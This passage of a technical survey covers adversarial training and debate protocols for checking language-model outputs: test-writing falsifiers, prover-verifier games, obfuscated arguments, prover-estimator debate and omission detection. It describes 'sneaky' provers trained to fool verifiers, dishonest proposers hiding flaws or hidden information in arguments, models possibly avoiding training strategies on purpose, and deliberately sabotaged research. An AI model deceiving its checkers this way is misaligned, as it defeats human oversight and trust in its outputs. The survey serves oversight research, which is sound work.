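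| 1 | 50% | Checks that cost about half as much as a confirmed error is worth |
| 3 | 75% | Review by experts, whose time is expensive |

If checking an attack costs K and a confirmed error is worth V, an attack is worth checking when its probability p of being right exceeds K/V. Setting the penalty c to K/(V − K) gives the falsifier the same threshold. For example, if an expert's review costs $75 and a confirmed bug is worth $100 to you, c should be 3. If the review costs $20, c should be 0.25.

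This assumes that the adjudicator is always right. If it upholds a fraction f of false alarms, an attack that the falsifier knows to be groundless has an expected reward of f − (1 − f)c. Bluffing loses reward on average only if the penalty c is greater than f/(1 − f). If the adjudicator upholds half of all persuasive false alarms, c has to exceed 1.

A high penalty can stall training, though. As the proposer improves, its errors become rarer and harder to spot, so the falsifier is less often confident enough to attack. If it stops attacking, neither model learns anything. It is probably better to train with a low penalty, while a machine checks the attacks, and switch to a high one when people start reading the reports.

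### Tests that are both valid and discriminating

When there is no reference program to supply the expected output, the falsifier has to write a complete test, with an input and the output it expects. A useful test is valid, meaning that the expected output is correct, and discriminating, meaning that the faulty program fails it. Take the faulty `largest` function, which ignores the last number in a list:

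| Input | Expected output | Valid? | Does the faulty program fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 3 | Yes | No |
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | No | Yes |
| [0, 1] | 0 | No | No |
| [0, 1] | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Only the last test is a refutation. If the falsifier were rewarded whenever the program failed a test, it could write wrong expected outputs like the one in the second row. Rewarding validity alone would let it earn the reward with easy tests like the one in the first row.

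Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, reward both properties. Their falsifier earns one reward if a correct program gives the expected output, and another if the faulty program then fails the test. It earns the second only when the test is valid. (There is a third reward for correct formatting.)

They also make the bugs harder as the falsifier improves. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, writes many solutions to a problem, and the system looks for one that passes the falsifier's current test but fails the full set of human-written tests. That program becomes the next target. The researchers didn't ask the model to plant bugs because they worried that the falsifier would learn to recognise artificial ones. GPT-4o-mini doesn't learn during this process, so only the falsifier improves.

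On 911 faulty programs, the 7-billion-parameter falsifier wrote a valid test that the program failed 36.99% of the time. The same model scored 14.37% before training, and UTGen, an earlier system that learned from a fixed set of examples, scored 16.24%. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, which reached 34.02% with a fixed set of bugs, and making the bugs harder added about three points.

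Changing the reward didn't remove the conflict between the two goals. The inputs most likely to expose a bug are often unusual, which makes the right output hard to work out. When Li and colleagues rewarded the falsifier for finding inputs that break the program, whatever output it predicted, 62.56% of its inputs could expose the bug, but only 44.67% of its tests were valid. When they rewarded only complete refutations, 67.72% of tests were valid, but only 47.53% of inputs could expose the bug. About 30% of the tests were usable under either reward.

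This is a strong reason to let a reference program, if you have one, supply the expected output. Every input in that 62.56% would then become a refutation, about twice as many as the falsifier managed when it also had to predict the outputs.

### Teaching validity first

A weak model may earn almost no reward if it must produce full refutations from the start. It has to find an input that breaks a particular program and predict the correct output for that input. If it nearly always fails, it has few successes to learn from. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*.

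Training has two stages. In the first, a test earns a reward of 1 if it isn't copied from the examples in the problem and the reference solution passes it. Once about 75% of tests earn this reward, the second stage begins, and a test earns 1 only if the reference solution passes it and a given faulty program fails it. The small model reached the second stage after 200 steps, and a 7-billion-parameter model reached it after 40.

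One model plays both roles here. The faulty programs are its own recent attempts at the problems, so the tests track its current weaknesses. Sharing one model could lead to collusion, in which both roles earn reward without testing anything. But the proposer's reward comes only from the dataset's own tests, so it gains nothing if the falsifier's tests are easy.

After training, the model writes N programs for each problem and a test for each program, runs every program on every test, and picks the one that passes most. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how often this picks a wrong program, assuming that at least one of the programs is correct:

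```
chance of picking a wrong program ≤ (N − 1) · exp( −K (δ − α)² / 2 )
```

K is the number of tests, and α is the share of tests with a wrong expected output. δ is the minimum, over all wrong programs, of the share of tests that are valid and that the program fails. The first stage is meant to lower α and the second to raise δ. The bound requires the tests to be independent and δ to be greater than α.

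Suppose there are 16 programs, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.4. With 16 tests, the right-hand side is about 7, which is uninformative as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. You would need 127 tests to bring it below 5%. The experiments used one test per program, so the evidence that the method works comes more from the results than from the theorem.

On the TACO set of programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's first-try success rose from 14.36% to 24.09%. When the model used its own tests to pick the best of 16 programs, its success rate was 35.35%, compared with 18.67% for the untrained model and 27.32% for a model trained to imitate verified counterexamples. Training the small model only to write programs improved its programs but barely improved its tests, so a good proposer doesn't automatically become a good falsifier.

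### Helpful and sneaky provers

Another approach is to train the proposer to write answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became accurate, but its solutions became so strange that people struggled to judge them.

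In their game, a large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. A prompt tells the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover earns it for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. After each round, the researchers train a fresh verifier on solutions from the current and earlier provers, using the known answers to label them.

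The best version of the reward put convincingness first, giving −1 to any solution with a below-average verifier score, whether or not it was correct. A version that put correctness first trained less well. The researchers suspect that it led the two kinds of prover to develop different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the maths.

Over the rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to fool the verifier. People who had 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws had become subtler. The researchers say this pilot study may have been flawed.

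Training also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. This counts against Irving and colleagues' argument that using the same network for both sides keeps the game fair, at least when the verifier has to judge alone.

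Training for legibility reduced accuracy. The game's prover solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved about 80%. The researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested getting around this by letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to write up the solution clearly. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver for correctness and then freeze it. A "faithful" translator rewrites its solution in a form that the verifier can check, keeping the same final answer, while a sneaky translator sees the correct answer and argues for a wrong one.

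The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, the faithful translator got 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. The comparison with the prover probably exaggerates the benefit, because the prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain much of its poor score. They also used old, small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

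"Faithful" here means only that the final answers match. If the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to present the wrong answer too, so the training reward penalises the translator for making wrong answers convincing. But the translation may give a completely different argument from the solver's, so it can help you check the answer without showing how the solver reached it.

### Resisting bad criticism

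A proposer that changes its answer whenever someone objects will ruin correct answers when the objection is wrong. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the Critic-Discernment Game to train against this. The proposer answers a maths problem. If its answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without correcting it. If the answer is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake. The proposer then decides whether to revise its answer, without knowing which critic it is facing.

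The proposer gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct, plus a bonus if its first answer was also correct. The helpful critic gets 1 when the proposer changes a wrong answer to a right one, and the misleading critic gets 1 when the proposer changes a right answer to a wrong one. The proposer has to judge whether the criticism is right, because it will lose correct answers if it always gives in and keep wrong ones if it never does.

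After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resisted the first round's misleading critic 56.3% of the time, up from 24.0%. Its accuracy at judging whether a step in a harder maths solution was correct rose from 55.4% to 67.5%. Its problem-solving scores rose less, from 85.3% to 86.8% on an easier set and from 49.4% to 51.7% on a harder one. Retraining the model on its own correct solutions gave similar gains in problem-solving, so the game seems to help mainly with recognising errors.

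Training with only one of the two critics made the model worse than the untrained one at checking and correcting its own work. Wang and colleagues got the best results by training the model to imitate successful games. DPO, which worked for *RLAC*, left the model worse at maths than before training, with a score of 46.0% on the harder set.

### What the equilibrium promises

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. In the ideal equilibrium of the game between proposer and falsifier, the proposer has its best possible chance of meeting every requirement. That chance may still be low, because a model that is too weak for a task can play as well as possible and still write faulty programs.

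Kirchner and colleagues prove a stronger result for a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. At equilibrium, the helpful prover is always correct and convincing, and no sneaky prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. But the proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models are more limited, and the researchers say they have no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently when the players are neural networks.

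Training is difficult partly because an equilibrium may require the players to randomise. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a game in which a generator corrupts correct reasoning steps and a reward model must detect the errors. It defines each player's strategy as a probability distribution over its possible moves, separate from the network's weights. Training changes only the weights, and the resulting strategies can keep cycling as each player adapts to the other.

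A small example shows how. Suppose a proposer can hide a bug in part A or part B of a program, and the falsifier has time to check only one part. At equilibrium, each picks A half the time, and the falsifier wins half the games. Now let the proposer pick A with probability ½ + u and the falsifier with probability ½ + v. The falsifier wins with probability ½ + 2uv. If both models take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the updates are

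```
u → u − 2ηv
v → v + 2ηu
```

Each step multiplies u² + v² by 1 + 4η², so the players spiral away from the equilibrium. The proposer favours A until the falsifier learns to check A, then switches to B, and the falsifier follows.

Training against a mixture of old and new opponents can dampen this, because the falsifier is still rewarded for finding bugs from earlier rounds. Kirchner and colleagues mix solutions from earlier provers into the verifier's training data. Kim and Lee do the same but give each round twice the weight of the one before.

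Training can also stop too early. If the falsifier stops finding errors, every answer earns the same reward and the proposer has nothing more to learn from. This happens when all the answers are correct or when the falsifier can't find the errors that remain, and the rewards are the same in both cases.

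## Checking arguments too long to test in one step

An adjudicator can run a short program or look up a fact in one step, but it can't check a million-step calculation that way, or a research report that rests on hundreds of separate decisions. If two players disagree about a conclusion, though, they must also disagree about some smaller part of the argument for it, so they can keep narrowing the dispute until the remaining part is small enough to check.

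### Narrowing by halves

Suppose the proposer adds up 1,024 expenses and the falsifier thinks the total is wrong. The adjudicator will check one addition but not 1,024, so the proposer states the running total after entry 512. The error must come later if the falsifier agrees with that figure, and earlier if it disagrees. Either way, 512 additions remain in dispute, and the proposer next states the running total at their midpoint.

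If the proposer's mistake is at entry 700, the dispute goes like this:

| Round | Proposer states the total after entry | Is that total right? | Entries still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641 to 768 |
| 4 to 9 | 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 | No, yes, yes, yes, no, yes | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

Both players now agree that the total after 699 entries is 34,950 and that entry 700 is 50. The proposer says the next total is 35,010. The adjudicator does one addition, gets 35,000, and upholds the attack. Doubling the number of entries adds only one round, so about a million entries would take twenty rounds.

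If the final total is wrong, the proposer can lie about a midpoint, but that only moves the error, because at least one step between the correct starting point and the wrong total must be wrong. If the total is right, an honest proposer gives correct midpoints, and the dispute ends at a correct addition whichever halves the falsifier picks. The falsifier needs to know the right total at each midpoint, so it has to do the whole sum itself.

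### Doubly-efficient debate

The original theory of debate assumed that both players had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption for the honest player, who wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Its protocols are doubly efficient because an honest player does little more work than the task itself requires, and the adjudicator does far less. For a calculation of T steps, the honest player's work grows roughly as T log T, while the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

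Some steps may be questions that only a person can answer. In one example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. The proposer searches the literature, throws out studies with clear methodological flaws and runs the statistics on the rest. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, and there may be hundreds of studies.

The simplest version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. The proposer writes out all its work, the falsifier identifies one step as mistaken, and the adjudicator checks only that step. Real people disagree, so in the full version the proposer states how likely a person is to agree with each judgement. Suppose it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in one study. If the falsifier disputes this estimate, human raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find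 a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes a limit, K, on their effect. If the probability of every judgement shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kε. The number of judgements needed then grows with K² instead of with the length of the argument, T. Even with K equal to 1, the published protocol draws about 20 million judgements on the disputed step, because it checks the stated probability to within 1/600. That figure depends on constants from a proof, which are probably much larger than they need to be. If K is as large as the square root of T, K² equals T and the protocol saves no judgements.

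Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that both models can predict human judgements accurately, and they leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. People settle disputes only during training. Afterwards, users trust the proposer's output unless the falsifier objects.

The most restrictive assumption is that the proposer writes out a complete argument, all of which a person could check given enough time. For a large change to a codebase, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dispute over such a change could go if the proposer had to explain only what the falsifier questions. The falsifier claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the falsifier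 disputes one call to a library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the falsifier replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the code.

### Obfuscated arguments

Expanding only the disputed parts saves a lot of work, but it lets a dishonest proposer choose parts that nobody can check. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

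Suppose the proposer supports a false conclusion with 1,000 subclaims that must all be true for the argument to hold. One is false, but neither player can tell which. Even if the falsifier can detect that the argument fails somewhere, it has to name one subclaim. A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the false one, and the proposer wins otherwise. If the proposer splits the chosen subclaim into 1,000 more in the same way, the falsifier's chance falls to one in a million.

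In an example from Barnes, slightly simplified here, x is the product of two huge primes. A standard test quickly shows that x isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. The proposer claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into 1,000 intervals and claims that each contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the falsifier would have to factor x to identify it. Repeatedly halving the range doesn't help, because choosing the correct half also requires finding where the factor is.

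A flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed to it, but nobody can point to the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Letting the falsifier win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere wouldn't work, because it could say the same about a correct argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

### Prover-estimator debate

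Their solution is to stop asking the falsifier to find the error. The falsifier, which they call the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The proposer, which they call the prover, then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. A debate goes as follows:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the falsifier states the probability that the answer is yes.
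2. The proposer says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The falsifier gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out what this implies for the original claim. The proposer gains if the result differs from the falsifier's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if the difference is in the other direction.
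5. The proposer picks the subclaim on which it thinks the falsifier is most wrong, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the verdict takes the place of the random draw.

The proposer's reward in each round is

```
r^k · s · (outcome − p)
```

where p is the falsifier's earlier probability, the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false, and s is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The falsifier gets the same amount with the opposite sign. The round number k counts down to 0, and r is less than 1, so the later rounds matter more. The proposer also gets a small reward of r^(d+1) at the start if a draw from the falsifier's first probability matches its answer, where d is the number of times the players split a claim.

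In the example with 1,000 subclaims, the falsifier can defeat the argument without knowing where the flaw is. It gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the one, so each has a probability of 0.999. These estimates are consistent with each other, so the proposer gains nothing in step 4. If the proposer picks a subclaim and says its probability is too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, which averages to zero.

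In general, the falsifier only needs probabilities that the proposer can't tell apart from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist, and that a falsifier can compute them without vastly more computing power than the proposer. Their proof starts from uniform guesses, corrects them whenever the proposer could exploit an error, and shows that a limited number of corrections is enough. But each correction uses the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure in practice, and the proof doesn't show that training will find the falsifier it proves to exist.

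The amount of computation the falsifier needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. An argument with 1,000 subclaims would have to be split into ten parts at a time, over three levels.

### Why the argument has to be stable

Suppose instead that all 1,000 subclaims are true and the conclusion is correct. A dishonest falsifier can give the same estimates as before. The proposer picks a subclaim and says "too low", a person confirms that the subclaim is true, and the proposer gains 0.001. Against an honest falsifier, with one split and r equal to 1/4, it would have earned 1/16, or about 0.06. The falsifier therefore does better by lying, and the proposer earns almost as little for the correct argument as for the obfuscated one.

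The protocol can tell the two apart only if small errors in the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, even if the errors are arranged in the most damaging way.

One example is a claim that holds if most of 99 published papers support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of them (about a quarter) must be wrong to remove the majority, but if only 50 do, one error is enough.

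| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 |
| All 1,000 steps of a proof have to hold | 1 | 1,000 |

The protocol sets r to 1/ρ so that the final rounds count enough to outweigh anything the falsifier gained earlier by lying. In the example, choosing ρ = 1,000 would protect the honest proposer but reduce its guaranteed reward from 1/16 to 1/1,000,000. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^d, so very sensitive arguments take too long to train on.

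Only honest proposers need stability, because without it the falsifier can still defeat wrong arguments but may defeat correct ones too. If a proposer can split a claim in several ways, only one of them has to be stable. The proposer must also be able to answer every subclaim it raises. This second condition matters because, as Irving explains in an online comment, mathematicians can re-encode almost any problem so that it appears to have plenty of independent evidence, but the models might then be unable to answer the new subclaims.

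An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the corrected definition uses the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong. The three authors who joined later found and fixed the mistake.

Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could prove the mathematical subclaims in Lean, a proof checker, and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence. This division seems sensible, since a proof checker can check every step of a proof, however long it is.

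### The protocol of October 2026

Prover-estimator debate has two further weaknesses. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it can fail on a particular one. The falsifier's best strategy also depends on the proposer's, so the falsifier has to keep adapting during training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses with a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument.

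The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. It loses if these answers don't imply the claim. The falsifier then calculates ρ, the argument's sensitivity to errors, and the proposer loses if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the falsifier picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the proposer has to defend it in the same way. A person judges the subclaim at the last level.

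If 66 of 99 papers appear to support the conclusion, the falsifier picks one of the 66. If the conclusion is wrong, at least 17 of them don't actually support it, so the falsifier has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a paper that doesn't. If only 50 papers appear to support the conclusion, the falsifier objects that the argument is too sensitive.

Over d levels, one run catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, and 191 runs raise it to at least 95%. With 99 subclaims in each split, a full check would cover 970,299 subclaims at the last level.

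An honest proposer with a stable argument always wins, and an honest falsifier catches a wrong answer at this rate, no matter how the other player behaves. Following the rules honestly is therefore always the best strategy for each player. The falsifier needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but it doesn't need to recognise errors. It samples subclaims, as an auditor samples receipts, rather than reading the argument closely.

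Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if people's judgements are available only as answers to questions. In the example above, with ρ equal to 4 at every split, any method needs at least 58 judgements to be right at least 95% of the time, counting the falsifier's own predictions of what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate can check such an argument with a single human judgement, but only because the players work through the whole argument themselves.

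The result also means that, even with better rules, checking the 1,000 subclaims that all have to be true would still take close to 1,000 judgements. To reduce that number, researchers would have to use extra structure in the problem or in human judgement.

### What happened in experiments

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 1 billion parameters, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. After every batch of debates, the researchers trained the falsifier to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. They updated the proposer by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

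Neither model learned much. The falsifier's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the proposer's average reward was mostly negative and its behaviour barely differed from the starting model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters didn't clearly improve either. In one debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the falsifier gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it had access to the passage.

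Guan and Hou compare these failures with what the theory assumes:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The falsifier's probabilities match how often claims are true | They varied widely and did not steadily improve |
| The proposer splits claims into stable subclaims | The subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| Each model learns to respond well to the other | The proposer hardly changed |
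| The judge's verdicts are reliable | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale. The evidence for this is weak, because a model that can't split a claim into relevant parts will fail under almost any rules, and they list the small models and shallow debates as limitations. The experiment does show that a reward with the right equilibrium may give a weak model nothing to learn from, but it doesn't show whether the protocol prevents obfuscation, since they didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They advise starting with subclaims that a machine can check, and training the falsifier to give accurate probabilities before it faces a proposer that is also learning.

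Irving thinks experiments in this field since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too underpowered to detect the problem.

*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) tested debate on a realistic task, in which a language model not trained as a judge had to tell sound AI safety research from research with subtle, deliberate flaws. Debate was also disappointing here, with little or no benefit over the judge working alone. Sending many agents to investigate separate, narrowly defined suspicions worked somewhat better, but the difference was within the noise. The project is still under way.

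The results are better where answers are clearly right or wrong. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat their baselines on code and logic problems once the judge was capable enough. In one successful pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and the slightly weaker Opus 4.5 judged. Perhaps debate helps when the judge can reliably settle the last, narrow question, which is much harder when that question is about research quality than when it is about a line of code.

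### What a safety case would still need

Researchers disagree about how much methods like these can achieve. In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, at the ILIAD III conference. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the task of aligning AI far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

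The theorems describe which strategies the rules would reward, assuming that training finds those strategies and that people judge the final questions well. They can't settle this dispute, because Yudkowsky's claim is about whether institutions could manage the whole task. Irving is also cautious about the remaining work. He and his co-authors write in their paper on prover-estimator debate that the wider safety case "has a lot more holes to fill".

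A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Irving and colleagues, 2025) outlines one. It argues that debate makes training reward the behaviour people want if the models are guaranteed to explore enough strategies during training, the problem of obfuscated arguments is solved, and the human input is good.

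The newer protocols partly solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, since they handle stable arguments but not long chains in which every step matters. The guarantee about exploration looks further away. In Guan and Hou's experiment, the proposer hardly tried anything new, and a more capable model might avoid certain strategies on purpose.

Human input may be the hardest to secure. Random errors in people's judgements tend to cancel out when many people answer, but shared errors don't, and training would reward a proposer for exploiting them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list shared errors as an open problem, along with the possibility that models might hide information in the subclaims they write. A proposer could hide information and still win every debate honestly, because the rules check only whether the subclaims are true and support the conclusion, not why the proposer chose them.

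## Finding what has been left out

In the games described so far, the falsifier attacks something the proposer wrote, such as a sentence or a subclaim, so it has nothing to quote when the proposer leaves something out. In *RLAC*, every attack on a biography has to point to a sentence, so a proposer that omits a fraudster's conviction can't lose as long as every sentence it writes is true.

Something is missing only if a requirement calls for it. Every biography leaves out nearly everything about its subject, and most of those omissions don't matter. For programs, tests often supply the requirement. If a sorting function has to handle empty lists and its author forgot them, a test with an empty list fails, and the omission shows up as an ordinary error. Prose can't be run, so somebody has to decide what it should contain.

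*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the difference between finding a wrong item and finding a missing one. Suppose a reviewer can name any item and learn for certain whether it belongs in the correct answer. The reviewer can expose a wrong item with one question, because it is already on the proposer's list. To expose a missing item, the reviewer must first think of it, which the proposer failed to do. If the proposer lists A and B, and the reviewer asks only about those, the replies are the same whether the correct answer is A and B or A, B and C. The reviewer therefore can't certify that nothing is missing without checking every candidate or knowing how many items there should be.

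### How the game rewards saying less

Suppose each statement in a text has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, and the falsifier finds every error. A text with 20 statements then passes 36% of the time, one with 10 statements passes 60% of the time, and an empty one always passes. The proposer can therefore raise its reward by cutting statements, without becoming more accurate.

*RLAC* limits this by fixing the number of sentences, but a sentence can hold more facts or fewer. The table gives the average number of right and wrong facts per biography:

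| Model and length | Untrained: right / wrong | Every fact checked: right / wrong | Game: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 sentences | 10.07 / 6.43 | 10.66 / 3.48 | 10.54 / 3.04 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8 sentences | 19.62 / 12.08 | 20.65 / 5.99 | 21.58 / 4.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 sentences | 12.65 / 5.53 | 13.31 / 3.63 | 13.14 / 3.37 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 sentences | 22.51 / 11.97 | 25.10 / 3.84 | 24.33 / 3.03 |

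The game produced fewer wrong facts than exhaustive checking in all four rows. It also produced fewer right facts in every row except Qwen3-4B with eight sentences, where it produced more. It always produced more right facts than the untrained model, so the proposer didn't simply learn to say less. But it made fewer claims in total than exhaustive checking in every row, as you would expect if it were penalized only for errors. The differences in right facts are small, at most one per biography, and are based on 50 people.

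The effect is much clearer when the falsifier doesn't learn. With a frozen falsifier, Qwen3-4B's eight-sentence biographies averaged 17.77 right facts and 3.77 wrong ones. That is fewer right facts than before training, but its accuracy was 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 it reached against a falsifier that kept learning. Choosing between the two proposers by accuracy would therefore favor the one trained against the frozen falsifier, even though it had learned to say less.

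Repeated review has the same bias if it can only remove things. Each round deletes some wrong items and adds none, so accuracy rises but the omissions remain. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a school assessment system, where models wrote answer keys and then attacked their own drafts. Wrong entries became rarer from round to round, but omissions became more common. A model grader attributed 316 failures to omissions and 33 to wrong entries. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the grader repeated its "fail" verdicts on such items only 25% of the time.

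### How well models notice what is missing

Some of the critiques that Saunders and colleagues studied in 2022 pointed out missing information. Later researchers tested separately whether models could notice omissions, by removing something and asking the models to find what was missing.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes). They gave 14 models the original and shortened versions and asked which lines were missing. The score, F1, falls if a model overlooks missing lines or lists lines that are still there. No model scored above 40.0 out of 100 on pull requests. When the researchers instead inserted lines that didn't belong, the three models they tested scored at least 86.2 on pull requests.

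A simple program that compares the two files would get every answer right. The models did much better when each gap was marked "missing line", with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on pull requests rising from 35.7 to 64.9. Fu and colleagues suspect that attention, which these models use to look up earlier text, has nothing to look up where text is gone.

Those models are old now, but the weakness hasn't disappeared. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine vision-language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on images edited to remove an essential part of an object. The models correctly reported that the part wasn't visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of cases, while people did so in 97.6%. The models may have relied on what such objects usually look like, so the cause could differ from the one in text.

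A more capable reviewer's detection rate can also overstate its ability. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a rule, 15 candidate words and a list of the words that supposedly satisfied the rule, and asked it to correct the list. The model found 64% of the planted omissions, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that were already complete. That difference is within the margin of error. The corresponding figures for planted wrong entries were clearly different, at 94% and 64%.

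The test closest to a falsifier's job comes from medicine, where AI tools draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered a single fact in accurate notes, then had model judges score the flawed and intact versions. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing (chance is 50%). The researchers' own company runs a judge of this kind. In a separate study of drafted messages, doctors caught only a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of errors.

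### Making an omission refutable

Suppose the proposer has to summarise this code change, in which a minus sign marks a deleted line and a plus sign marks a new one:

```
  def download_report(user, report_id):
-     if not user.can_read(report_id):
-         raise PermissionDenied()
      report = load(report_id)
-     return to_html(report)
+     return to_pdf(report)
```

Suppose the proposer summarizes a code change as "Reports now download as PDF files instead of HTML." This is true, so a falsifier that looks for false statements finds none. But the change also deleted the access check, so anyone can now download any report. There are four ways to penalize the proposer for this omission.

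**The proposer must claim completeness.** The rules require every summary to end with the sentence "These are all the changes to what users can see or do." One unlisted change refutes this claim. The falsifier submits the deleted check and a user who has no permission to read report 7. The adjudicator runs both versions of the code and finds that the old one raises an error, while the new one returns the report. It then confirms that the summary doesn't mention this change and upholds the attack.

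The scope of the claim must be chosen carefully. If the proposer had to list "all the changes", the falsifier could win by pointing to a renamed variable, but if the proposer only had to list "the main changes", it could argue that the access check wasn't one of them.

If a rule defines the cases, the proposer should state the rule and let a program list the cases. Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to pick out the words that met a simple condition from a short list, and the models scored between 0.26 and 0.48 out of 1. When the same models wrote the condition as a small program, they scored at least 0.98. Here, a script could list every function that loads a report without calling `can_read` first.

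**Let the falsifier write the requirements first.** The falsifier reads the code change but not the summary, and lists what a summary has to report:

1. Users no longer need permission to download a report (critical).
2. Reports download as PDF instead of HTML (minor).

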